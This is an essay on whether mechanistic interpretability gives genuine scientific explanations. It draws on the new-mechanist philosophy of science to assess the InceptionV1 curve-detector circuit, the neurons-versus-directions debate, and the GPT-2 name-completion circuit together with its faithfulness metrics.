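# Does mechanistic interpretability give genuine scientific explanations?

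## What philosophers call a mechanism and what interpretability researchers look for

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers choose the layout, but an automatic training procedure sets the strengths, often billions of them. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to label a photograph "dog" or predict the next word of a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover that method. To explain a network's behaviour, researchers look for the internal parts that cause it and try to show how those parts work together.

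Biologists explain muscle contraction and protein synthesis by describing mechanisms, and since the 1990s a group of philosophers known as the new mechanists has worked out what such explanations involve. Whether interpretability research gives explanations of this kind depends on two questions. The first is whether a network can be explained by describing mechanisms at all. A sceptic might say that a network is a piece of mathematics and has no mechanisms, or that a good explanation of it need not mention them. The second is whether there is enough evidence that a given published finding describes a mechanism, which someone may doubt even if they accept that networks have them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives a reason for this second doubt. An analysis may identify a computation that contributes to a behaviour but miss others that also contribute,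 so it is hard to tell whether the computation it found would be sufficient.

### A small example

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, use the example of a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given the letters ABABA, the model predicts B. Attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, help make this prediction. Some heads pick out an earlier A, and others attend to the letter that came after it. Researchers call the combination induction heads.

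A unit's activation is the number it takes on for a given input. A feature is something the network tracks, such as "the letter before this one was an A". Researchers use "feature" for both the property and the internal pattern that tracks it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend using the distinction philosophers of mind make between content (the property) and vehicle (the internal pattern). A vehicle may be a single unit or a pattern spread over many. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour, here the two groups of heads and the links between them.

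Researchers test a proposed circuit by interfering with it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to an average. If ablating the heads stops the model from predicting B, they made a difference to that prediction. Patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. A researcher could run the model on ACACA, store the activations of the heads that attend to the following letter, and insert them while the model processes ABABA. A shift in the prediction from B towards C would indicate that those heads carry the information about which letter comes next.

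Even in this toy case, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the explanation leaves out how the model identifies ABABA as a repeating pattern of two letters, and how it gets from attending to the earlier letters to predicting B.

### Four uses of one word

Some work called "mechanistic interpretability" does not resemble this example. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term. In the narrow technical sense, the work must find causal mechanisms inside the network that explain some or all of the change from input to output. In the broad technical sense, the term covers any description of a network's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever a particular community of researchers produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI.

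Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts on image classifiers by researchers at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification and which were then attracting much suspicion. The approach was new to research on image classifiers. In 2021 the programme moved to language models, where researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the insides of networks since about 2016 and had already argued over correlation and causation. The newcomers mostly didn't engage with them. "Mechanistic" came to indicate who had written a paper more than what the paper did, and many of the older community later adopted the label too, because it had attracted money and attention.

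The term's meaning has continued to shift. A forum post, *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, reports that it now covers any technique that uses weights or activations to understand or predict behaviour, and that the original project of reverse engineering is now called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. A commenter asked whether people really apply the term to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations, and a reply said they do, citing the posters at a 2026 workshop.

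The comparison with biology is worth arguing about only if "mechanistic" is meant in its narrow technical sense. A probe may show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. Some researchers require even more, a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads by themselves would not meet that standard. The philosophers are more lenient and allow that an incomplete description of a mechanism can explain something.

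### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

New mechanism developed in opposition to the view that to explain an event is to derive it from a law of nature. A well-known problem for that view is that we can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The new mechanists instead studied how biologists and neuroscientists explain things in practice.

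Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen described a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Stuart Glennan later proposed a minimal definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes as broadly accepted. It says that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Glennan's definition requires neither regularity nor function, so a mechanism may work only once and need not serve any purpose.

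The standard example is how the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when touched on the head. Touch-sensitive neurons turn the pressure into an electrical signal, intervening networks of neurons pass the signal on through chemicals such as glutamate, and motor neurons drive the muscles that move the worm backwards. Craver, Glennan and Povich stress in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) that this is a mechanism for backing away when touched. There is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. By the same reasoning, a language model has mechanisms only for the particular things it does, and if a behaviour is described vaguely, it is unclear what belongs to its mechanism.

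Organisation matters because an unorganised collection of parts has only the sum of their properties. The other requirements are fairly loose. A mechanism may involve chance, contain loops, or have components that are spread out rather than in one place. The last point matters for neural networks, where a single function often involves many units.

A mechanism differs from even a reliable regularity. The new mechanists call a model phenomenal if it describes a system's inputs and outputs but leaves out the relevant causal structure between them. Their stock example is explaining a sleeping pill by its "dormitive virtue", which merely repeats that the pill makes people sleep. David Kaplan and Carl Craver therefore require the variables of an explanatory model to correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables to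 correspond to causal relations among the components. An explanatory model need include only some of the relevant details. "The model continues repeated patterns" is a phenomenal model, though it predicts B after ABABA as well as the induction-head account does. The induction-head account, if true, also describes some of the causal structure that produces the prediction.

New mechanists distinguish a description of how parts might produce a phenomenon from a description of how they actually do. An algorithm that yields the same outputs as a network only describes how the network might produce them, until further evidence shows that the network actually works that way.

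### Finding the working parts

Many parts of a worm play no role in its backing away. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for identifying the parts that do, which he called mutual manipulability. To show that a part is relevant to a system's behaviour, it is enough to show that some change to the part's activity changes the behaviour and that some change to the behaviour changes the part's activity. A touch neuron passes the test because the worm fails to reverse when the neuron is silenced, and the neuron fires when the worm is tapped so that it reverses. Mere correlates fail the test. Blood flow in the brain rises while people perform mental tasks, but on Craver's account preventing the rise would not prevent the performance, so the extra blood flow is not part of the mechanism.

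The half of the test that changes the whole to see whether the part changes soon proved problematic. Craver had borrowed the notion of an ideal intervention, which must affect the supposed effect only through the supposed cause. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's reversing, not a separate effect of it, so nobody can change the reversing first and wait for the change to reach the neuron.

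Craver and colleagues accept that wholes and parts do not cause each other, and they rebuild the test around a process with an input (the tap) and an output (the backward movement). A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two, and three experiments together establish this:

- Tap the head while blocking the neuron, and find that the reversal fails or changes.
- Stimulate the neuron directly, and find that the worm reverses.
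- Tap the head, observe the reversal, and find that the neuron was active.

They add a matching condition, which requires both experiments to involve the same activity. If a tap makes the neuron fire in oscillating bursts but the experimenter's current makes it fire at a steady 80 spikes a second, the experimenter has studied two different activities, even if she calls both "activation".

This recipe applies to networks with little change. Ablating a head during a run on ABABA is an experiment of the first type, patching can serve as the second, and recording activations on ordinary inputs is the third. The matching condition also applies, and it is easy to violate. For example, setting an activation to zero may put the network into a state it never enters on real text.

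Any component that passes the revised test is a working part, but some working parts fail it. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one may change nothing, although both belong to the mechanism. A backup component in a network could mislead an ablation study in the same way. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test therefore cannot show which parts lie outside a mechanism, and so cannot separate good explanations from bad ones. They also object that it reduces the relation between a mechanism and its parts to ordinary causation. The second objection need not worry interpretability researchers much, since they are looking for the causal steps between prompt and answer. The first should worry them more, because proposing a circuit means claiming that its components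 matter and, at least roughly, that the others do not.

### Whether a causal explanation needs a mechanism

Interventionism, which James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), sets a less demanding standard for explanation because it doesn't require a description of parts. To explain an outcome is to show how it would have been different if something else had been different. More exactly, X is causally relevant to Y if Y would change under an intervention on X that affects Y only through X.

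The ideal gas law shows the appeal of the interventionist view. It states that pV = nRT, where p is a gas's pressure, V its volume, n its amount, T its temperature and R a constant. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the law helps to explain the popping without describing molecules, because we can use it to work out how the volume would have differed had she heated the balloon less. Michael Rescorla makes a similar case for models of perception that treat seeing as statistical inference. We can use such a model to work out what a person would have seen under different light, or after different experience, without describing neurons. Woodward applied the interventionist view to neuroscience in *Explanation in Neurobiology* (2014). On his account, a model that meets the interventionist conditions is explanatory whether or not it is mechanistic.

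Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, think this disagreement is mostly a confusion about what needs explaining. If we ask why Anna's balloon popped, we want an etiological explanation, which cites earlier causes. She heated it, and the gas law is a good part of the answer. If we ask why gases expand when heated, we want a constitutive explanation, which describes inner workings. The law only restates this question in symbols, and a proper answer has to describe the molecules. Mechanists of Craver's type accept interventionism as an account of causal relevance but deny that it suffices for constitutive explanation.

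Siegel and Craver's reason is that there are "too many true interventionist counterfactuals that are explanatorily empty", so intervening on something can change an outcome even if that thing isn't part of the mechanism. This matters to anyone who relies on ablation. If surgeons remove a brain region and the patient can no longer complete memories, the region may be part of the mechanism, or the surgery may have caused swelling nearby. If stimulating the region produces memories, the current may have spread to its neighbours.

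The interventionist challenge therefore does not remove the demand for mechanisms in networks. "The model answered B because the text repeated AB" is a fine etiological explanation, and one can obtain it without examining the model's internals. Interpretability researchers want to know how the repetition leads to the answer. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to, since Siegel and Craver allow that a model of a mechanism that captures its organisation but omits the details of its parts is a genuine, if incomplete, constitutive explanation. Causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a simple algorithm with interventions on a network, could therefore provide explanations of this kind.

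### Whether everything is a mechanism

If mechanisms can be spread out, irregular and purposeless, it is fair to ask what would not count as one. Hochstein discusses this complaint in *Mechanistic Mayhem* by comparing signalling between nerve cells with a flowing liquid. The parts involved in signalling have distinct roles, so swapping ion channels for neurotransmitters would stop it, whereas the molecules in a liquid can be exchanged for one another without changing the flow. A loose definition of "mechanism" would include the liquid and everything else, while a strict one would include very little. Michael Silberstein, whom Hochstein quotes, applies this dilemma to the brain. In his view, much of what the brain does depends on the overall pattern of its networks and is partly insensitive to the wiring below. He thinks that either mechanistic explanation fails in such cases or "mechanism"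 has become so broad that the term is trivial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists things that are not mechanisms, including correlations, mere spatial arrangements, mathematical proofs and fundamental laws. The list shows that the notion of a mechanism has some content, but not that it has enough.

The worry is sharper for neural networks because a network, unlike a brain, can be inspected completely. A computer can list every multiplication and addition that leads from ABABA to B. That list appears to satisfy Glennan's minimal definition, since it has parts, activities and organisation that are together responsible for the output. If a mechanistic explanation required nothing more, every network would have one as soon as its training ended, and interpretability researchers would have nothing left to explain. It is also unsettled what the parts are. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory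 Strategy for XAI*, applies new mechanism to deep learning but concedes that it may be unclear how network structures qualify as entities, and assumes that artificial neurons are abstractions of physical hardware components.

It is sensible to grant that networks have mechanisms in the minimal sense, but this settles little. The new mechanists' other norms are what distinguish good explanations from poor ones. An explanation should leave out what is irrelevant, be correct about what it includes, and be intelligible to someone with the right background. The complete list of a network's operations is correct, but it includes a great deal that is irrelevant and is unintelligible even to someone with that background.

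### Real structures and understanding

Those norms concern both the world and the reader, and philosophers have argued about which comes first. On the ontic view, the explanation is the real structure itself, so a cut brake line explains a crash whether or not anybody says so. On the epistemic view, explanations are answers that people give to why-questions. As Bechtel puts it, "mechanisms do not explain themselves". Defenders of the ontic view reply that we can judge an answer good or bad only by whether it picks out the right structures.

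Interpretability needs something from each side, because the list of a network's operations is real but explains nothing to anyone, while a tidy story about a circuit may satisfy every reader and still be false of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the ontic side in their definition of the field. Its explanations must be about the network itself, identify causal processes, be falsifiable, and be ontic, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, explains as referring to real entities within the model. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. In practice the two positions may be closer than they sound, because a decomposition that refers to nothing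 real in the network is unlikely to keep predicting the results of interventions.

Earlier philosophy of explainable AI, the wider effort to make AI decisions understandable, focused on the person who lacks understanding. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, follow Paul Humphreys and Carlos Zednik in treating opacity as missing knowledge of a system's epistemically relevant elements, roughly the patterns that sustain its behaviour and bear on what somebody wants to know. The same network can therefore be more opaque to a patient than to its developer. Kathleen Creel distinguished knowledge of the algorithm as a whole from knowledge of its realisation in code and knowledge of a particular run on particular hardware and data. Someone can fully inspect a trained network's code and a run of it without understanding the algorithm it has learned, which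 mechanistic interpretability tries to recover.

Many older tools explain a decision after it is made, without examining the model's internals. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour and reports which input features mattered most. Cynthia Rudin objected in 2019 that such methods lack the detail needed to understand what the black box is doing, and urged developers to build interpretable models instead. Will Fleisher defended the methods as idealisations, arguing that a simplified model can give understanding even though it is strictly false, as idealised models do elsewhere in science. He has a point, since the new mechanists also permit idealisation. But they require an idealised model to convey something about how the mechanism works, and they would class a linear model of a network's inputs and outputs as a phenomenal model, which describes behaviour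 without describing the mechanism that produces it.

Mechanistic interpretability also explains models after they have been trained, so Rudin's objection applies to it unless its findings supply the detail she found missing. Kästner and Crook think it can supply that detail if researchers study trained networks much as biologists study organisms. Their main example is an image classifier.

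## The curve detectors of an image classifier: is a circuit a mechanism?

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred kinds of dog. From 2018 to 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues at OpenAI tried to work out how it does this. They gave the most attention to ten neurons that respond to curved lines. Kästner and Crook build their case for mechanistic interpretability on that work.

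InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each layer contains many filters, which are small grids of weights (connection strengths) that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position. The OpenAI group calls each filter a neuron. Neurons in the first layer take in pixels, and those in later layers take in the previous layer's activations.

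### Identifying the curve detectors

InceptionV1 was trained to give images the correct category labels, not to detect curves. To find out what its neurons responded to, the researchers used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. They did this for the first five layers and sorted the neurons into families by what the images showed, such as edges, colour contrasts, lines or curves. The ten curve neurons are in the last of these layers, called 3b. They all respond most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds to a different orientation.

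The image that activates a neuron most may be unlike any the network normally processes. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore checked one of the ten neurons against real photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Strong activations went with curves at the right orientation. Weak activations were much more common and matched curves much less consistently. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's output. They attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, and they did find faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it is the weakest part of their evidence.

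Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks or a few kinds of round object. To rule this out, the researchers drew curves of varying radius and orientation. These bare curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and colour and filling made little difference. To test whether the neuron responded to any shape pointing the right way, the researchers drew angles and gradually rounded off the corners. The activation rose as the shapes came closer to curves. However, barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" is a simplification, although a good one.

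### Tracing the circuit and rebuilding it

To find out what makes these neurons respond to curves, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined the weights that connect them to simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. Each connection is a 5×5 grid of weights. When the two neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the arc of a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along that arc. When they respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so the earlier neuron suppresses the later one.

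The researchers traced the connections back to the pixels in this way. Neurons in the first layer detect edges. Later layers combine edges into rough lines, then into lines and small curves, and finally into the curves of layer 3b. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

Olah then wrote a short program that used this description to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, without any training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-built curve neurons with the originals by showing both the same drawn curves. The two sets of neurons responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

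Kästner and Crook recognise three activities in this research that are familiar from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a phenomenon into simpler functions, such as detecting edges and lines. Localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Recomposition rebuilds the system from what the researchers think they have learned. Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built copy as a severe test, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and very probably would have agreed less well if it were false.

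Someone who had badly misunderstood the circuit would be unlikely to build a working curve detector, so this test was fairly severe, though drawn curves are easier to detect than curves in photographs. The match is good evidence that the described design can detect curves. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses that design, because a different design that detected curves equally well could also have matched. Most of the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes from the trained weights, which the researchers had read before they built the copy.

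Rabiza applies the same three activities to one case from language modelling and one from image recognition, using research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He concludes that searching for mechanisms can uncover elements of a network that traditional explainability techniques may miss.

### Whether the circuit meets the conditions

The curve circuit fits the conditions for a mechanism well. It explains a specific phenomenon, which is that ten neurons respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Its parts are neurons that excite or inhibit neurons in the next layer. Their organisation matters, since a neuron would no longer detect a curve if the weights within a 5×5 grid were shuffled, even though their values would be the same. The account also leaves out enough detail to be intelligible, unlike a list of 50,000 parameters.

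Craver's test of mutual manipulability requires evidence that changing a part changes the behaviour. In a network, researchers can often calculate such a change without running the experiment. Before the network replaces negative values with zero, a neuron's total is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where each a is the activation of a neuron in the previous layer, each w is the weight on its connection, and b is a constant. Silencing the first of those neurons removes exactly w₁a₁ from the total. No biologist can do this for a worm. For the curve neurons the sum is only approximate, because Olah and colleagues merge two successive filtering steps into one and ignore the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

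The researchers also don't understand the role of many small weights in the circuit, which is a larger gap. They saw no sign that these weights make the neurons fire for anything other than curves, and they conclude that any such effect must be rare or weak. That conclusion is reasonable for the neurons' main function, but it would not justify claiming that everything outside the described circuit is irrelevant.

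With that reservation, the circuit is a mechanism for detecting curves, and the evidence for it is unusually varied. The circuit does not explain how InceptionV1 labels a photograph, because detecting curves is only an early step. Neurons in the next layer use the curve neurons' outputs to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, and many more layers follow.

### Interpretability as a natural science

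Olah's group had compared its work to biology before the philosophers did. *Zoom In* likens feature visualisation to the early microscope and circuits research to the study of cells. It also borrows Thomas Kuhn's idea of a field without a paradigm, whose members disagree about what to study and how to judge results. Machine learning researchers tend to judge an interpretability method by whether it scores well on a benchmark or helps users. Olah and colleagues propose instead to study a network empirically, as biologists study an organism, and to make falsifiable claims about it. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

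Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* reports an experiment of this type. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. When the researchers removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This connects a circuit to the labels the network assigns, which the comparison of drawn curves did not do.

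Researchers still compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that it "aims to be the biology of deep learning". They want a separate theory, learning mechanics, to be the physics of deep learning. It would predict aggregate quantities, such as how a network's error changes during training, while interpretability researchers would study the parts of particular networks. The dog-head experiment is better evidence that interpretability is a natural science than the comparison with biology is, because the experiment could have shown that the edit had no effect.

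### From one circuit to a whole network

Kästner and Crook want "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model and not only how it detects curves. They complain that most work on explainable AI takes a divide-and-conquer approach, matching a separate method to each question and audience, so the findings never add up to an understanding of the system. They think society needs that understanding to use AI safely, because no one can test a system on every input it might receive.

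Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that sticking a written label such as "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and a method that highlighted the label as important would not have explained it. The researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases. This success came from learning one fact about CLIP's internals, so it supports looking inside models but gives little reason to think that anyone must, or can, understand a whole model.

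The new mechanists' view also makes the holistic aim awkward. If each mechanism is for some phenomenon, an explanation of a whole network would be a collection of mechanisms for everything it does, plus an account of how they interact. Cammarata and his colleagues spent months on ten neurons, though they had expected to need a week. In a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, by then an old and small model, quite well. He added that no one understood any non-trivial network.

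Kästner and Crook reply to several objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that large models have too many parameters. They answer that researchers look for patterns, which may involve many parameters and recur many times. The curve circuit supports this reply, since its ten neurons share one design in different orientations. Another objection is that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network does. They answer that scientists can invent new ones. *Zoom In* gives a good example, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. The researchers had not expected such neurons and were puzzled at first. But a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this contrast, so the neurons help to find the object's edge.

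Other critics say that biology is a poor guide because nobody understands the brain either. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers have complete access to a network's weights and can run any experiment they like on it. Critics also say that networks may not divide into parts with distinct functions. Kästner and Crook treat this as a matter of degree, which only further research can settle. They concede that mechanistic knowledge will never predict everything a model does after deployment, but think it will generalise better than the alternatives.

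Kästner and Crook reply less convincingly to the objection that the research is too slow to keep up with new models. They expect findings about one model to transfer to others, because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should arrive at similar solutions. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other image classifiers, but they called their evidence anecdotal, and curves are a simple property that almost any vision system could use. Kästner and Crook also suggest that slowness has an advantage, since a requirement to explain a system before deploying it would give political institutions time to react. That may be a good argument for the requirement, but it does not make the explanations easier to find.

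### Neurons or directions

The curve detectors were a convenient case because each neuron appeared to detect one feature. Deeper in InceptionV1, the same researchers found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron that responds to five unrelated features connects to another that also responds to five, the connection could relate any of 25 possible pairs of features, and nobody can read an algorithm from it.

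*Zoom In* proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network may track more properties than it has neurons by assigning each property a pattern spread over several neurons. The essay's evidence was a car-detecting neuron whose output seemed to spread, in the next layer, over neurons that mainly detected dogs. If superposition is common, the network's working parts are directions, meaning fixed combinations of activations across a layer, rather than individual neurons.

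Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present in the input x. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so only a few are active for any one image.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the five early layers that Olah's group had studied. The ten curve neurons had left gaps at some orientations, and Gorton found directions that filled several of them. The 2020 study had suggested that neurons with two preferred orientations helped to cover the gaps. Gorton's autoencoder split one of these double-curve neurons mainly into two directions for single curves and a third that responded to both. The third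 shrank as Gorton increased the penalty. Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim a general trend. Still, they mean that the list of parts depends on the method, even for the best-studied neurons in the network.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the superposition reading of InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he reports that no later neuron recovers the supposed car pattern from the dog neurons. He blames the muddle in the network's late layers on flaws in its architecture. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He argues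 that many apparently unrelated jobs are connected by their history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, had denied that the neuron responded to anything common to both, and had cited feature visualisation as proof. Feature visualisation alone can evidently mislead experts, which is a good reason to value the drawn stimuli, weight analysis and hand-built copy in the curve study.

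Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view of neurons using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to a language model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the topic is a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it contributes the same thing in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Judging neurons by their contributions fits the new mechanists' approach, which identifies a part by what it does in the mechanism. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained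 methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Not everyone accepts the return to neurons. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job.

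An explanation may also be too long for anyone to follow, even if each neuron in it is intelligible. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter at any one time. In one language model, setting all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each relevant group to zero raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

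### Levels of explanation

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, which tries to locate the patterns in a trained model that correspond to high-level concepts and processes. They offer it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, by which they mean dividing networks into circuits. Kästner and Crook count it as mechanistic interpretability because they think a component can be any structure that serves a function, even one distributed over many neurons. Their view of components seems right, but locating the pattern for a concept identifies at most one part of a mechanism. A mechanistic explanation also requires knowing what produces the pattern and what the pattern affects.

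Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true decomposition because of how biologists work. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and a simple activity at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. Which level matters most depends on the researcher's goals. Williams and colleagues use this point to reject the charge by Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, since someone can look for mechanisms without thinking that the lower ones are more real or more important. The curve study supports them, since it explains the circuit in terms of edges, lines and curves and uses the individual weights as evidence.

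Their argument does less to settle the dispute between neurons and directions. The two are competing ways to divide up the same layer, 3b, and neither is a lower-level mechanism inside the other. They can lead to different conclusions about whether the network has a detector for curves at a given orientation. The test that Williams and colleagues favour, support for prediction and intervention, could decide between them. Sparse autoencoders start at a disadvantage because they only approximate the activations they describe, while the network uses the neurons' activations themselves. Directions may still be preferable if interventions on them have more predictable effects, and the answer could differ between layers or models.

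## Circuits said to produce an answer: what shows that one is the explanation?

The curve circuit explains how ten neurons respond to part of an image, many layers before the network gives an answer. In language models, researchers have looked for circuits that account for the answer itself. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the one that became the most studied. The paper tested GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards, on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

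### The name-completion circuit

A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule. Three groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads register, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads do the same job by another route.
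- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Other heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of the right name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers normally do little, but they copy the name when the researchers ablate the regular name movers.

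The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output using path patching, which patches only along chosen routes through the model. They also tested what individual heads do. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The researchers then set three tests for the circuit as a whole. All three use F, the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name, averaged over many sentences. F is 3.56 for the whole model, M. To measure F for the circuit, C, they ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over similar sentences containing three different names.

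To be faithful, a circuit C must score close to the full model M, so |F(M) − F(C)| must be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score. This is behavioural faithfulness, because the test compares only outputs.

Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Each is faithful, but neither is a complete explanation. To detect such cases, the researchers removed a set of heads K from both the circuit and the whole model, and checked whether

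|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stayed small. It did when they chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. A head passes if there is some set of other heads such that, once they are removed, removing it too changes the circuit's score. Every head passed, though some changed the score by only about 1% of its original value.

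The backup heads show why faithfulness was not enough to establish the circuit as the explanation. When the researchers ablated all the regular name movers, the score fell by only 5%. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit. The analysis also left out the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, although the model could not do the task when the researchers ablated every such layer after the first.

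Another experiment supports the circuit as an explanation. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When both were repeated, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the circuit did predict its effect.

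### What the scores depend on

The 87% figure depends heavily on the method of measurement. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) evaluated the same circuit in other reasonable ways. The score rose substantially when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. It tended to fall when they used activations from one other sentence instead of an average, or when they ablated at every position in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others gave scores below zero. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases.

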